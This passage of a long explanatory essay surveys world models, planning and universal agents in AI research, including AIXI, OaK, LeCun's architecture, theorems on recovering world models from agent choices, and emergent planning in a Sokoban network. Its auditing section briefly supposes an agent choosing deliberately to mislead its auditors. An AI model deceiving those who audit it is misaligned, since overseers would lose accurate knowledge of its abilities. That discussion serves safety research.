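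The alternating "max" and "Σ" signs represent the planner. Each Σ averages over the observations and rewards the agent might receive next, and each max picks the best action given what the agent will have seen by then. The search covers every possible sequence of actions and outcomes up to step m. "Arg max" returns the best action rather than its value.

Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so AIXI treats it as 80% likely. Both programs predict a reward of 1 for going left. For going right, the shorter predicts 0 and the longer predicts 3. With one step remaining, going right has an expected reward of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so AIXI goes left. With three steps remaining, it goes right first to find out which program is correct. If the longer one is correct, AIXI keeps going right and earns 9 in total.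 Otherwise it earns 0 on the first step and 2 by going left twice. The expected total is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, which is more than the 3 it would get by always going left.

AIXI therefore explores when it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring, without the special bonus that Dyna needed to find the shortcut in its maze. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, describes deciding when to explore as one of three problems that AIXI solves in principle. The others are learning an unknown environment and giving up small rewards now for larger ones later.

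Hutter and Shane Legg also built a measure of intelligence on the same idea. An agent's score is its average expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. No agent can score higher than AIXI, but this guarantee covers only the average and depends on the weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", a choice of weights that makes AIXI almost certain it will receive zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. AIXI may then never depart from that policy, and so never learn that the belief is false.

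No computer can run AIXI, because some programs run forever without producing the next output and no general method can identify them all. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as "limit-computable", meaning that a machine could produce a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one, although nobody could tell when it had. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that AIXI is not even limit-computable. One obstacle is that a machine cannot always determine whether two actions have exactly the same value. Another is that, with an infinite horizon, the usual definition of value assumes the agent will survive forever. They changed that definition and accepted any action within a small margin of the best, which made the resulting agent limit-computable.

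A version that only considers programs up to l bits long, and runs each for at most t steps, is computable but far too slow to use. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) puts its computing time at about t × 2ˡ. For programs of 100 bits, or about a dozen typed characters, that is more than 10³⁰ times t. A much cruder approximation learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

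AIXI shows that perfect prediction and exhaustive planning would be enough for general intelligence, at least by Hutter and Legg's measure, but not that both are necessary. Until 2026, every agent that theorists had proved optimal in this setting used an explicit model of its environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced one that doesn't. The agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward over a fixed number of steps after each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, without simulating what will happen during those steps. Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable settings, AIQI's performance eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible if its set of candidate predictors includes the correct one. The proof assumes unlimited experience, so it doesn't show that AIQI would learn quickly.

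Genewein and colleagues even use AIXI to argue that language models could lead to general intelligence. The predictor can handle most of AIXI's computation, and they regard training a huge network to predict internet text as a limited approximation of that predictor. The next step would be to add explicit planning. They leave open how far reinforcement learning has already taught language models to plan without an explicit planner.

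### Sutton's agent that builds its own abstractions

Sutton, who designed Dyna, has proposed a design for agents with limited computing power. In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (2022), which *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) quotes, he describes four components: a policy, a value function, a transition model (or world model), and perception, which condenses the agent's observations and actions into the state that the other three use.

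An agent that plans one small movement at a time can't plan a day's work. Sutton's OaK ("options and knowledge") architecture is meant to solve this. An option is a way of behaving that continues until it reaches some result, such as an open door. *The Oak Architecture* (NeurIPS) sets out five steps by which an agent would create and use options. For example, the agent starts to represent whether a door is open, sets itself the task of opening it, and learns an option that does so. It then learns a model of where that option leads, and uses the model to plan with "open the door" as a single step.

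In Dreamer 4's Minecraft test, people wrote the list of stages that led to a diamond, whereas an OaK agent would have to discover such stages itself. Danijar Hafner, who led the work on Dreamer 4, also says the main thing its world model lacks is planning over longer periods, according to *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese feature on world models (Jiang, 2026).

Sutton thinks designers cannot supply these abstractions in advance because the world is too complicated. "You have to be able to get more complex [at runtime]," he said in an MIT lecture that The Tech (2026) reported. Every part of OaK therefore keeps learning throughout the agent's life. Neural networks are bad at this because they often overwrite what they knew when they learn something new, and over time they can lose the ability to learn at all. Sutton criticizes current models for this, The Decoder reports, but OaK, which is still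 more a research plan than a working system, needs a solution too. According to galtay, who attended a 2025 talk on OaK, Sutton called inadequate learning algorithms the biggest bottleneck, and his ideas did not seem fully worked out.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect agents to become superhuman by learning mainly from the results of their own actions. An agent that acts can keep generating new data, so it isn't limited to what people have already found out and written down. Such agents would learn over long streams of experience instead of short, separate conversations. They would use world models and check their reasoning against what they observe.

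This is an argument for reinforcement learning, and only partly for a separate world model and planner. Silver and Sutton include OpenAI's Deep Research among the early signs of the new era, as The Decoder notes. That system is a language model trained on browsing and reasoning tasks. If language models keep improving through reinforcement learning, the forecast could come true without an architecture like OaK.

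### LeCun's seven modules

LeCun, who helped invent the neural networks that recognise images, asks how babies learn basic physics with little interaction and how teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours (LeCun, 2022). He argues that rewards carry too little information to explain this. An occasional reward gives a learner a few bits, whereas predicting the next frames of a video gives it millions. He therefore wants agents to learn mostly by watching.

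His proposed agent has seven modules:

| Module | What it does | Closest equivalent in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for a task and sets subgoals | None |
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world | The encoder |
| World model | Predicts the states that would follow from possible actions | The world model |
| Intrinsic cost | Measures "discomfort" by fixed, built-in rules | The reward function, with the sign reversed |
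| Trainable critic | Predicts future intrinsic cost | The value function, with the sign reversed |
| Actor | Proposes actions and looks for the sequence with the lowest cost | The policy and the planner |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs, from which the critic learns | The store of past experience |

The agent can act in two ways. In Mode 1, the actor reacts directly to the current state. In Mode 2, the agent plans much as TD-MPC2 does, but looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. The Mode 1 policy also learns from the actions found in Mode 2, much as MuZero's policy learns from its search, so a skill that at first needs careful planning can become automatic.

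For longer plans, LeCun adds a second world model that predicts further ahead in less detail. Its plan sets targets for the detailed model, which works out the movements. This addresses the same problem as Sutton's options. The configurator is the vaguest module, and the lecture's closing slide labels it with a question mark. LeCun would fix the intrinsic cost permanently, though safety researchers dispute whether that would control what the agent learns to pursue.

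LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build such systems at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI). Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that AMI raised about $1 billion in its first funding round. The public evidence for the design still comes mainly from Meta. In August 2026, Jiang described Meta's V-JEPA 2 as the fullest demonstration so far, and Meta also built the stronger RoboJEPA, released in October. Both systems support LeCun's claim that a robot can plan with predictions in latent space. But they are given their goal as a picture, so they don't test the intrinsic cost, the critic or the configurator.

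Other supporters of world models disagree with LeCun about how much detail to discard. Hafner told Jiang's source that Dreamer 4 learns from pixels but also makes its predictions in an abstract space. Randall Balestriero, who has worked with LeCun, said the biggest unknown is how to tell whether a model has kept the information an agent will need.

### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, predicts in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021) that AGI will have a learned world model, a planner, a learned value function and a reward function that programmers write. He gives three main reasons. Such a system would be a natural extension of MuZero. Evolution seems to have already produced roughly this design in the human brain, so he considers the route realistic and the alternatives less certain. And both AI researchers and neuroscientists are working towards it, which makes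 it more likely that someone will build it.

*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) develops the claim about the brain. Byrnes thinks that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns its model of the world from scratch. The reward function, in the older hypothalamus and brainstem, makes pain bad and, when a person is hungry, food good. He argues that it is also the ultimate source of desires for friendship and justice, which he thinks learning to predict can't produce alone. He points out that if programmers set MuZero's reward to zero in every situation, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice.

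The dopamine recordings and rat experiments described earlier fit parts of this account but don't establish all of it. Byrnes acknowledges that many evolutionary psychologists reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Researchers who compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network also reject it. If evolution built a lot of knowledge into the brain, the brain's learning method might not be enough for general intelligence without it.

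Byrnes also calls the brain's method a "yet-to-be-invented variation" on model-based reinforcement learning. Even if he is right, the brain shows only that some version of the design can reach general intelligence. Larger versions of MuZero or Dreamer might lack whatever makes the brain's version work. He expects superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years, but says it could take more or less time.

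### Learning from less experience

A more practical argument for world models is that they help agents learn from less experience, as Dyna's did in the maze. Model-free agents have since caught up on some standard tests. One, Atari 100k, allows an agent about two hours of play in each game. EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, exceeded average human performance on it in 2021. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer et al., 2023) introduced BBF, a model-free agent that performed about as well with much less computation. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto et al., 2025) introduced MR.Q, which was competitive with general methods such as Dreamer 3 while using one configuration for both robot control and Atari.

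BBF and MR.Q both learn to predict their own future latent states during training, because this gives the network much more to learn from than rewards alone. Neither searches through possible futures or practises on imagined ones. In these tests, much of the benefit of a world model seems to come from learning to predict, and an agent can get that benefit without planning. Planning may matter more when goals change or tasks are longer, but Atari scores don't measure performance in those conditions well.

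### The success of language models

Developers build the leading language models of December 2026 by first training a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, then using reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning and tool use. Genewein and colleagues list some of the results. OpenAI's models have proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. They have also found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. AI has also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. No agent with a separate world model and planner has shown anything like this range of abilities.

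Zhu suggests that predicting text can teach so much about acting because text is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences. Continuing a story after someone drops a glass requires a model to predict the result of an action, and continuing a story about someone who wants a drink requires it to predict an action that serves a goal. The same training therefore teaches something like a world model and something like a policy, without separating the two.

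Byrnes replies that people who are impressed by exam results overlook how much these systems can't do. He says that language models fall "wildly, comically short" of being able to write a business plan, found a company and build it up over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. He attributes their abilities overwhelmingly to imitation, and doubts that they can work things out far beyond what people already know, as human societies do. The new proofs make that doubt harder to defend, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But language models still can't build a company on their own, and Genewein and colleagues also list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of current models. MuZero and Dreamer are even further from running a company, though, so these weaknesses are no evidence that their design would do better.

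LeCun replies that language models are useful and good with symbols, but argues that a four-year-old has taken in more information about the physical world by looking at it than the largest chatbot has from text. Two results provide some support for this. V-JEPA 2-AC needed little robot video to learn to move cups, and Dreamer 4 beat an agent built on a vision-language model at Minecraft. These are small advantages in narrow tasks, and they don't show that an agent needs physical understanding to do mathematics or write software.

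### Joining language models to world models

The two approaches can also work together. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) observes that reinforcement learning has worked best where actions are quick to try, as in games, mathematics and coding. By contrast, a robot has to move in real time, and a laboratory experiment can take months.

Slow results also cause a problem because the agent's policy may have changed many times before they arrive. Standard methods correct for this by weighting an old action by how much more likely the current policy is to take it than the old one was. If each of 100 updates made the action 5% more likely, its weight would grow to about 131, and that one result could dominate the agent's learning. Methods that cap the weight avoid this, but can learn almost nothing from old results.

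Yang proposes that language agents should practise mostly in a learned world model and use the real world to collect data and check results. The data would improve both the agent and the model. The proposal applies Dyna's scheme to general agents and adds models of realistic tasks and of the cost of each action.

*CivWorldBench* (2026) tested a simpler combination in a strategy game with cities, taxes and armies. Language models served as world models and advised the agents playing the game. Adding the advisers' plans to the options raised scores by 2.36 points over choosing only among the agents' original plans and their own revisions. In one case, the adviser Opus corrected an agent that had treated a possible loss as certain. Opus redirected the agent's remaining gold to one well-defended unit, which saved two cities. In another, the adviser Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences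 against an attack that never came, and the agent's research suffered.

Opus and Sol improved decisions more than a third adviser, Kimi, although Kimi was better at forecasting how the game would develop. Opus and Sol were better at working out what opponents believed and what an action would change. This fits with the work of Grimm and colleagues on value equivalence, which proved that a model can be more accurate overall and still be worse for choosing actions.

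### A loosely defined term

The debate is harder to settle because people use "world model" to mean very different things. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains in Jiang's article that the term now stands for everything current AI lacks. She thinks a compressed model that an agent can use to run simulations would be a real improvement. But researchers haven't agreed on what it should represent, or shown that an internal picture of physical reality would produce general intelligence. She also doubts that it would automatically give a system a sense of what it doesn't know.

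Companies apply the term "world model" to video generators, game simulators and robot planners. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes LeCun calling it a buzzword. He uses it to mean something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". This definition is close to the one in reinforcement learning, but doesn't specify how the agent must store or use its predictions. Under it, a language model that can reliably predict what its next command will do to a computer would have a world model, even though no engineer gave it a separate one.

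## Does a general agent need a world model at all?

An agent could acquire a world model without an engineer designing one, but it might not need to. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a robot can act competently without a full internal model of its surroundings. A well-known theorem from 1970 proves less than its reputation suggests, though it seems to contradict Brooks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the stronger result that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out how the agent's environment behaves from the agent's choices alone. The proof does not show whether the agent uses this knowledge to plan.

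### Robots without a map

Brooks was reacting to robots like Shakey, from the late 1960s. Shakey built a model of its surroundings from sensor readings, then planned a route inside the model. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) complains that such robots were extremely slow, even with the most powerful computers available and in specially prepared rooms. They spent most of their computing time on perception and building the model. One of them, the Stanford Cart, lost track of its position when the sun moved and the shadows shifted.

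Brooks preferred robots whose simple circuits respond directly to what the sensors detect. He argued that most of what people do each day is routine and involves little planning. He also thought a complete internal model was impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action. His slogan was that the world is its own best model, since a robot that can sense its surroundings again has less need to store a description of them. His argument is against complete models, so it allows for a robot with a rough model of what its actions do.

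The 1970 theorem came from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Their "good regulator theorem" holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that critics have found the definitions of "model" and "goodness" too loose, and have found it unclear whether the proof establishes the theorem as stated.

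As Richens and colleagues explain, Conant and Ashby showed, under several strong assumptions, that a regulator that makes its system as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby called this fixed rule a model. By that definition, even a regulator that does the same thing in every state, such as a heater that never switches off, could count as having a model of its system.

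*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) offers a more careful version. If an agent keeps its environment in good condition, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about that environment and updating them. But the observer chooses that interpretation, and a simpler model might describe the agent better, so the theorem doesn't show what the agent has learned.

### What counts as a general agent

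Richens and colleagues start from a Markov decision process with no reward function. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. The agent always sees the full state.

The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states immediately, on the next step, or eventually. A goal can also specify an action. Longer goals consist of several such sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. Some goals offer alternatives, such as requiring a maintenance robot to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

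An agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Two numbers, the maximum goal depth n and the failure rate δ, describe how good it is. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent would repair the machine or find an engineer 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition places no conditions on the agent's internal workings or training.

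Theorem 1 covers any such agent with n greater than 1. From its policy alone, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time, this gives:

| Goal depth | Largest error at a failure rate of 0.1 | Largest error at a failure rate of 0.9 |
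|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 |

At depth 11, the guarantee is weak even for the better agent, because the estimate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. The guarantee becomes useful when the agent can handle long goals. An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on goals of depth 1,001 must contain about as much information as one that is nearly optimal at depth 101.

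The bound is weaker for rare events. If an action has a 1% chance of causing an accident, then at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error can be as large as 1.5 percentage points, so the estimate could be anything from zero to 2.5%. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent may never need to learn about such transitions.

### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof turns the agent's choices into a measurement. Take the can-collecting robot from Sutton and Barto's textbook, and suppose that its battery survives 30% of the searches it makes on a low charge. An observer who doesn't know this figure gives the fully charged robot a goal with two alternatives:

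- search now, and later have the battery survive at most k of ten low-charge searches; or
- wait now, and later have it survive more than k of the ten.

The robot can't change the odds that the battery survives a search. It can only pick the more likely alternative, and its first action shows the observer which one it picked.

When k is 2, the first alternative has a 38% chance of success and the second has 62%, so the best robot waits. When k is 3, the first has a 65% chance, so the best robot searches. The observer raises k one step at a time, sees the robot switch at 3, and divides 3 by the ten attempts to get 0.3. A less competent robot makes the estimate less precise. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be from 0.2 to 0.4.

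Each attempt adds two sub-goals, making a low-charge search and getting a particular result, so ten attempts plus the first action make a goal of depth 21. More attempts give a finer estimate, so the error shrinks as the depth grows. The observer can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome to recover the whole transition function.

This method fails for an agent that only has to look one step ahead. If two actions are equally likely to lead to a state X, they are equally good choices for reaching X, whether the probability is 1% or 99%. The agent's choices can show which action is more likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. In Theorem 2, Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect choices on one-step goals can't be used to bound the transition probabilities. An agent therefore doesn't need a world model for such goals.

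They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 for goals up to depth 10 and 0.034 for goals up to depth 50, and levelled off at 0.031. With 500 steps it never fell below 0.15, probably because the observer can't recover a better model than the agent has.

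Every agent in the test failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence, yet the procedure still recovered the agents' world models from their choices alone. However, each agent had learned an explicit model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model an agent already has, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one.

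### Randomised agents and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent doesn't choose actions at random and that it sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For randomised agents, the recovery works only if the failure rate is below one half. In the battery example, exactly one of the two alternatives will come true, so a robot that tosses a coin between them succeeds half the time whatever the odds are. That is at least half as good as the best robot, so an agent with a failure rate of one half could choose this way and reveal nothing about the odds. Below one half, the recovery works but is less precise than for deterministic agents. For a transition that happens half the time, with a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the largest error is 0.12 instead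 of 0.075.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original goals allow successes and failures to come in any order, so a goal of exactly 25 successes in 50 attempts covers more than 100 trillion sequences. Cifuentes uses goals that allow only two sequences, for example, either one success or several failures in a row. If the battery survives 30% of the time, the chance of three failures in a row is 34%, and the chance of four is 24%. An optimal agent therefore prefers three failures to one survival, but one survival to four failures. These two choices alone show that the survival probability is between 0.276 and 0.318.

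The result for hidden states is less informative than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. There is also no penalty for taking a long time, so after its first action the agent can move at random until it happens to reach the right states. It only needs to know the odds when it chooses that first action. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if time mattered. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that can't tell any states apart could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

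Agents in practice often have to work out hidden facts from experience. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that isn't told which of several possible environments it is in. They prove that if a nearly optimal agent must pass through the same point in two environments that require different actions there, its memory at that point must differ between the two. If the memory also holds enough information to predict values for a rich set of test goals, an observer can use it to reconstruct what each action does nearby.

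Yamin and colleagues tested agents in a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent knows whether its goal is up or down, but in half of the episodes the up and down controls are swapped. Without memory, an agent can succeed at most 50% of the time. The memoryless agent succeeded 19% of the time, which they attribute to contradictory training signals that left it hesitating at the fork. Agents with memory succeeded between 75% and 88% of the time.

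A simple classifier then predicted from each agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. When the agents first reached the fork, its accuracy was no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor reveals the answer. After they had tried one arm and come back, its accuracy was at least 97% for the agents with memory and still at chance for the one without. Reconstructing the effects of actions was harder. For the best of these agents, a decoder using the agent's memory cut the error at the fork from 46% to 17%.

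### Recovering a model from value estimates

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, recover a world model from an agent's value estimates. In Q-learning, the environment is fixed and the agent adjusts its values until they satisfy the Bellman equation. In their method, P-learning, the values are fixed, and the procedure adjusts a candidate world model until it satisfies the same equation:

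Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g) ]

Here g is a goal with its own reward function, and the sum runs over the possible next states. Each goal the agent has learned adds an equation for the unknown probabilities P.

One goal may not be enough to identify the correct model. In the earlier example of value equivalence, an action led to X or Y with equal probability. A false model in which it always led to Z gave the right value for the first task, but the wrong one once Y became worthless. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the only model that gives the right values for both tasks is the true one, with probability 1/2 for X, 1/2 for Y and 0 for Z.

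Letcher and colleagues proved that if every action has only one possible outcome, exact values for a single goal are enough to recover a world model for almost any reward function. If outcomes are random, values for as many goals as there are states are generally enough, and fewer will do if each action can lead to only a few states. They recovered nearly perfect models in three versions of FourRooms, a grid of four connected rooms. It took one goal when movement was deterministic, four when there was wind, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

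They also trained agents on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agents learned to move the fingertip to any of four positions, far fewer goals than the theory requires. The agents' value estimates were only roughly right, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the recovered model was 0.00012. Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model. These were almost optimal at reaching a distant position, a particular pair of joint angles and a particular speed, although the original agents had never trained on angles or speeds.

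More capable agents also contained more accurate models. Across Reacher agents with networks of different sizes, the rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of its recovered model was −0.98. This evidence is strong, but it covers only one simple environment. Unlike the agents in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, these agents learned no explicit model, so they provide a better test of whether model-free training can produce a world model.

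Another test used MountainCar, in which a car has to get out of a valley. One agent trained only on reaching positions and another only on reaching speeds. The models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this to mean that agents with very different goals can learn similar models. But the models also shared most of their errors, and some of these may come from using the same recovery method on both agents.

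### How much an agent with one goal reveals

Most of these results assume an agent that can pursue many goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) describes the goals used by Richens and colleagues as unnatural, and considers a single reward function instead. It finds that in an environment with n states and m actions, an optimal policy for that function reveals exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment.

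There are mⁿ ways to assign one of m actions to each of n states. If an observer starts with no reason to favour any environment over another, each of these policies is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore leaves only 1/mⁿ of the environments possible. With 20 states and five actions, this gives the observer about 46 bits of information about the environment. A full world model of such an environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities, far too many for 46 bits to specify.

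This helps reconcile the theorem with AIQI, the universal agent that predicts its total future reward without simulating what happens in between. AIQI pursues a single reward signal, so it isn't the kind of agent Richens and colleagues define. Brooks's robots, which performed a narrow range of routine tasks, needn't have contained much of a model either.

### Containing a model and planning with it

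Richens and colleagues say that an agent "contains" a world model if an observer can recover one from its policy. They say explicitly that this doesn't show the agent plans with it. For example, an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every history would meet the theorem's conditions. Looking up an action in the table involves no prediction, but an observer could still recover the transition probabilities from it.

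The theorem therefore gives only limited support to the design with a separate world model and planner. Richens and colleagues argue that because a general agent has to learn a model anyway, developers lose a key reason to avoid explicit ones. An explicit model can also make learning more efficient, and is easier to inspect. But the theorem can equally support the opposite approach, because developers may not need to build a world model if training on many goals produces one as a by-product.

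Efficiency is a better argument for explicit models. Letcher and colleagues cite earlier work on environments whose rules fit in a circuit exponentially smaller than the one needed to compute the optimal values. In such environments, an agent that stores the rules and computes answers when it needs them can be far smaller than one that stores all the answers. This makes the giant table implausible as a general agent, but it doesn't show whether a trained network will learn to plan. Researchers have to look inside the network to find that out.

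The real world also breaks the theorem's assumptions. It isn't finite for practical purposes, its rules can appear to change, and agents see only part of it. The assumption that an agent can always get back to any state excludes irreversible actions, which include many of the most dangerous ones. The battery test works because the robot can run its battery down repeatedly, but the same test can't be used for destroying a particular power station, because an agent can't do that repeatedly. The error bound therefore doesn't apply directly to a robot in a city or a language model using a computer, though these gaps don't make it likely that a general agent could know nothing about its world.

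### Using recovery to audit an agent

Several AI safety proposals need an accurate model of the world to check whether an agent's plans are safe. Richens and colleagues worry that model-free agents could become capable in environments that people don't know how to model. Their theorem may solve this problem, because people would be able to recover the missing model from the agent's choices, and the model would be more accurate for more capable agents. Their procedure doesn't need access to the agent's weights, whereas P-learning needs the agent's value estimates and the reward functions behind them.

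The original method is hard to use in practice because it requires competence on so many goals. Letcher and colleagues put the number at roughly d × n² × m, where d is the depth, n the number of states and m the number of actions. An environment with 20 states and five actions would need about 200,000 goals at depth 101. P-learning avoids these long goals, but its inventors haven't tested it in very large finite environments, and they leave auditing tools to future work.

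A deeper problem is that both methods assume the auditor knows the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues describe how any two of the environment, the goal and the policy can reveal the third. If the auditor is wrong about the goal, the recovered model will be wrong too. Suppose the can-collecting robot has come to prefer waiting, so until k reaches 6 it keeps choosing the alternative that begins with waiting. The auditor would conclude that the battery survives 60% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. An agent could also make such choices deliberately to mislead its auditors.

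Running the robot would expose the error, because when k is 5, the alternative it chooses succeeds only about 5% of the time, while the other would succeed 95% of the time. But if an agent is dangerous, the auditor may want the model in order to avoid running the agent.

Even an accurate model of the environment doesn't reveal what the agent will try to do, but it can reveal abilities that the agent's training goals would not suggest. For example, the Reacher agents trained only on positions, yet their value estimates contained enough information to control the arm's speed.

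## Can a network learn to plan without being given a planner?

The results on recovering world models don't show whether an agent uses what it knows to plan. Researchers have answered this for one small network by looking inside it. The network learned a box-pushing puzzle through model-free training, without being given a world model or a planner. It still builds routes, drops the ones that run into walls and follows the one that remains. The evidence for language models is thinner. Some choose a rhyme before they start the line that will contain it, but researchers disagree about how many do this and how much the choice shapes the rest of the line.

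### What counts as planning

MuZero clearly plans, because its programmers wrote the search. A model-free network has no such code, so researchers need another test for planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence what it does.

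A common first step is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts something, such as the agent's later moves, from a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. A correct prediction also doesn't prove that there is a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a language model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later outputs, although counting in twos requires no plan. Researchers therefore also change the suspected plan inside the network and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

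### Thinking time in Sokoban

The main test case is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced a network for such puzzles called the DRC, short for "deep repeated ConvLSTM". Later work examines a version with three layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer keeps a memory between moves, stored as numbers on a grid that matches the puzzle's.

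After a billion steps of ordinary model-free training, the DRC solved 99% of unseen levels from the easiest of three sets. An earlier agent designed to simulate future steps solved 84%. The DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

Guez and colleagues then made the trained network take no action for up to ten steps at the start of each level. Nothing on the board changed in that time, but the network solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The delay would help a network that searches ahead, but not one that only stores a reaction to each position. A simpler recurrent network didn't improve. Conventional search still solved more of the hardest levels, but took much longer. A larger DRC solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% in ten hours.

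*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a DRC retrained from scratch. The benefit of eight extra steps of computation appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. In many levels, the network also learned to wait a few steps before acting, without being forced to.

Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planning procedure almost perfectly. But behaviour alone can't rule out that the network is using complicated rules of thumb that happen to work better when it has more time to apply them.

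### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues guessed that a network planning in Sokoban would track, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The researchers trained probes to read these values from the 32 numbers that a layer holds for each square. These probes did far better than probes given only the puzzle itself, so the network must have worked out much of the information. Across the whole board, the values formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

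The routes grew several at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the decoded plan began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked and then switched to a longer one. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plan better matched the agent's later actions. These results suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but much of the evidence comes from examples the researchers chose.

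The evidence that plans affect behaviour is stronger. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then edited the network's memory, adding the pattern that the probe had learned for "never" on the squares of the short route and the pattern for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar strength. There were 200 levels of each type.

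| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random pattern | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns also worked fairly often, and their success varied a great deal, so disruption alone may explain part of the weaker result for boxes in the first layer, but it can't explain the results in the third layer. The timing is also consistent with planning, since the network began to benefit from extra thinking time during the first 50 million steps of training, as the plans decoded by the probes became more accurate.

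### How the search works

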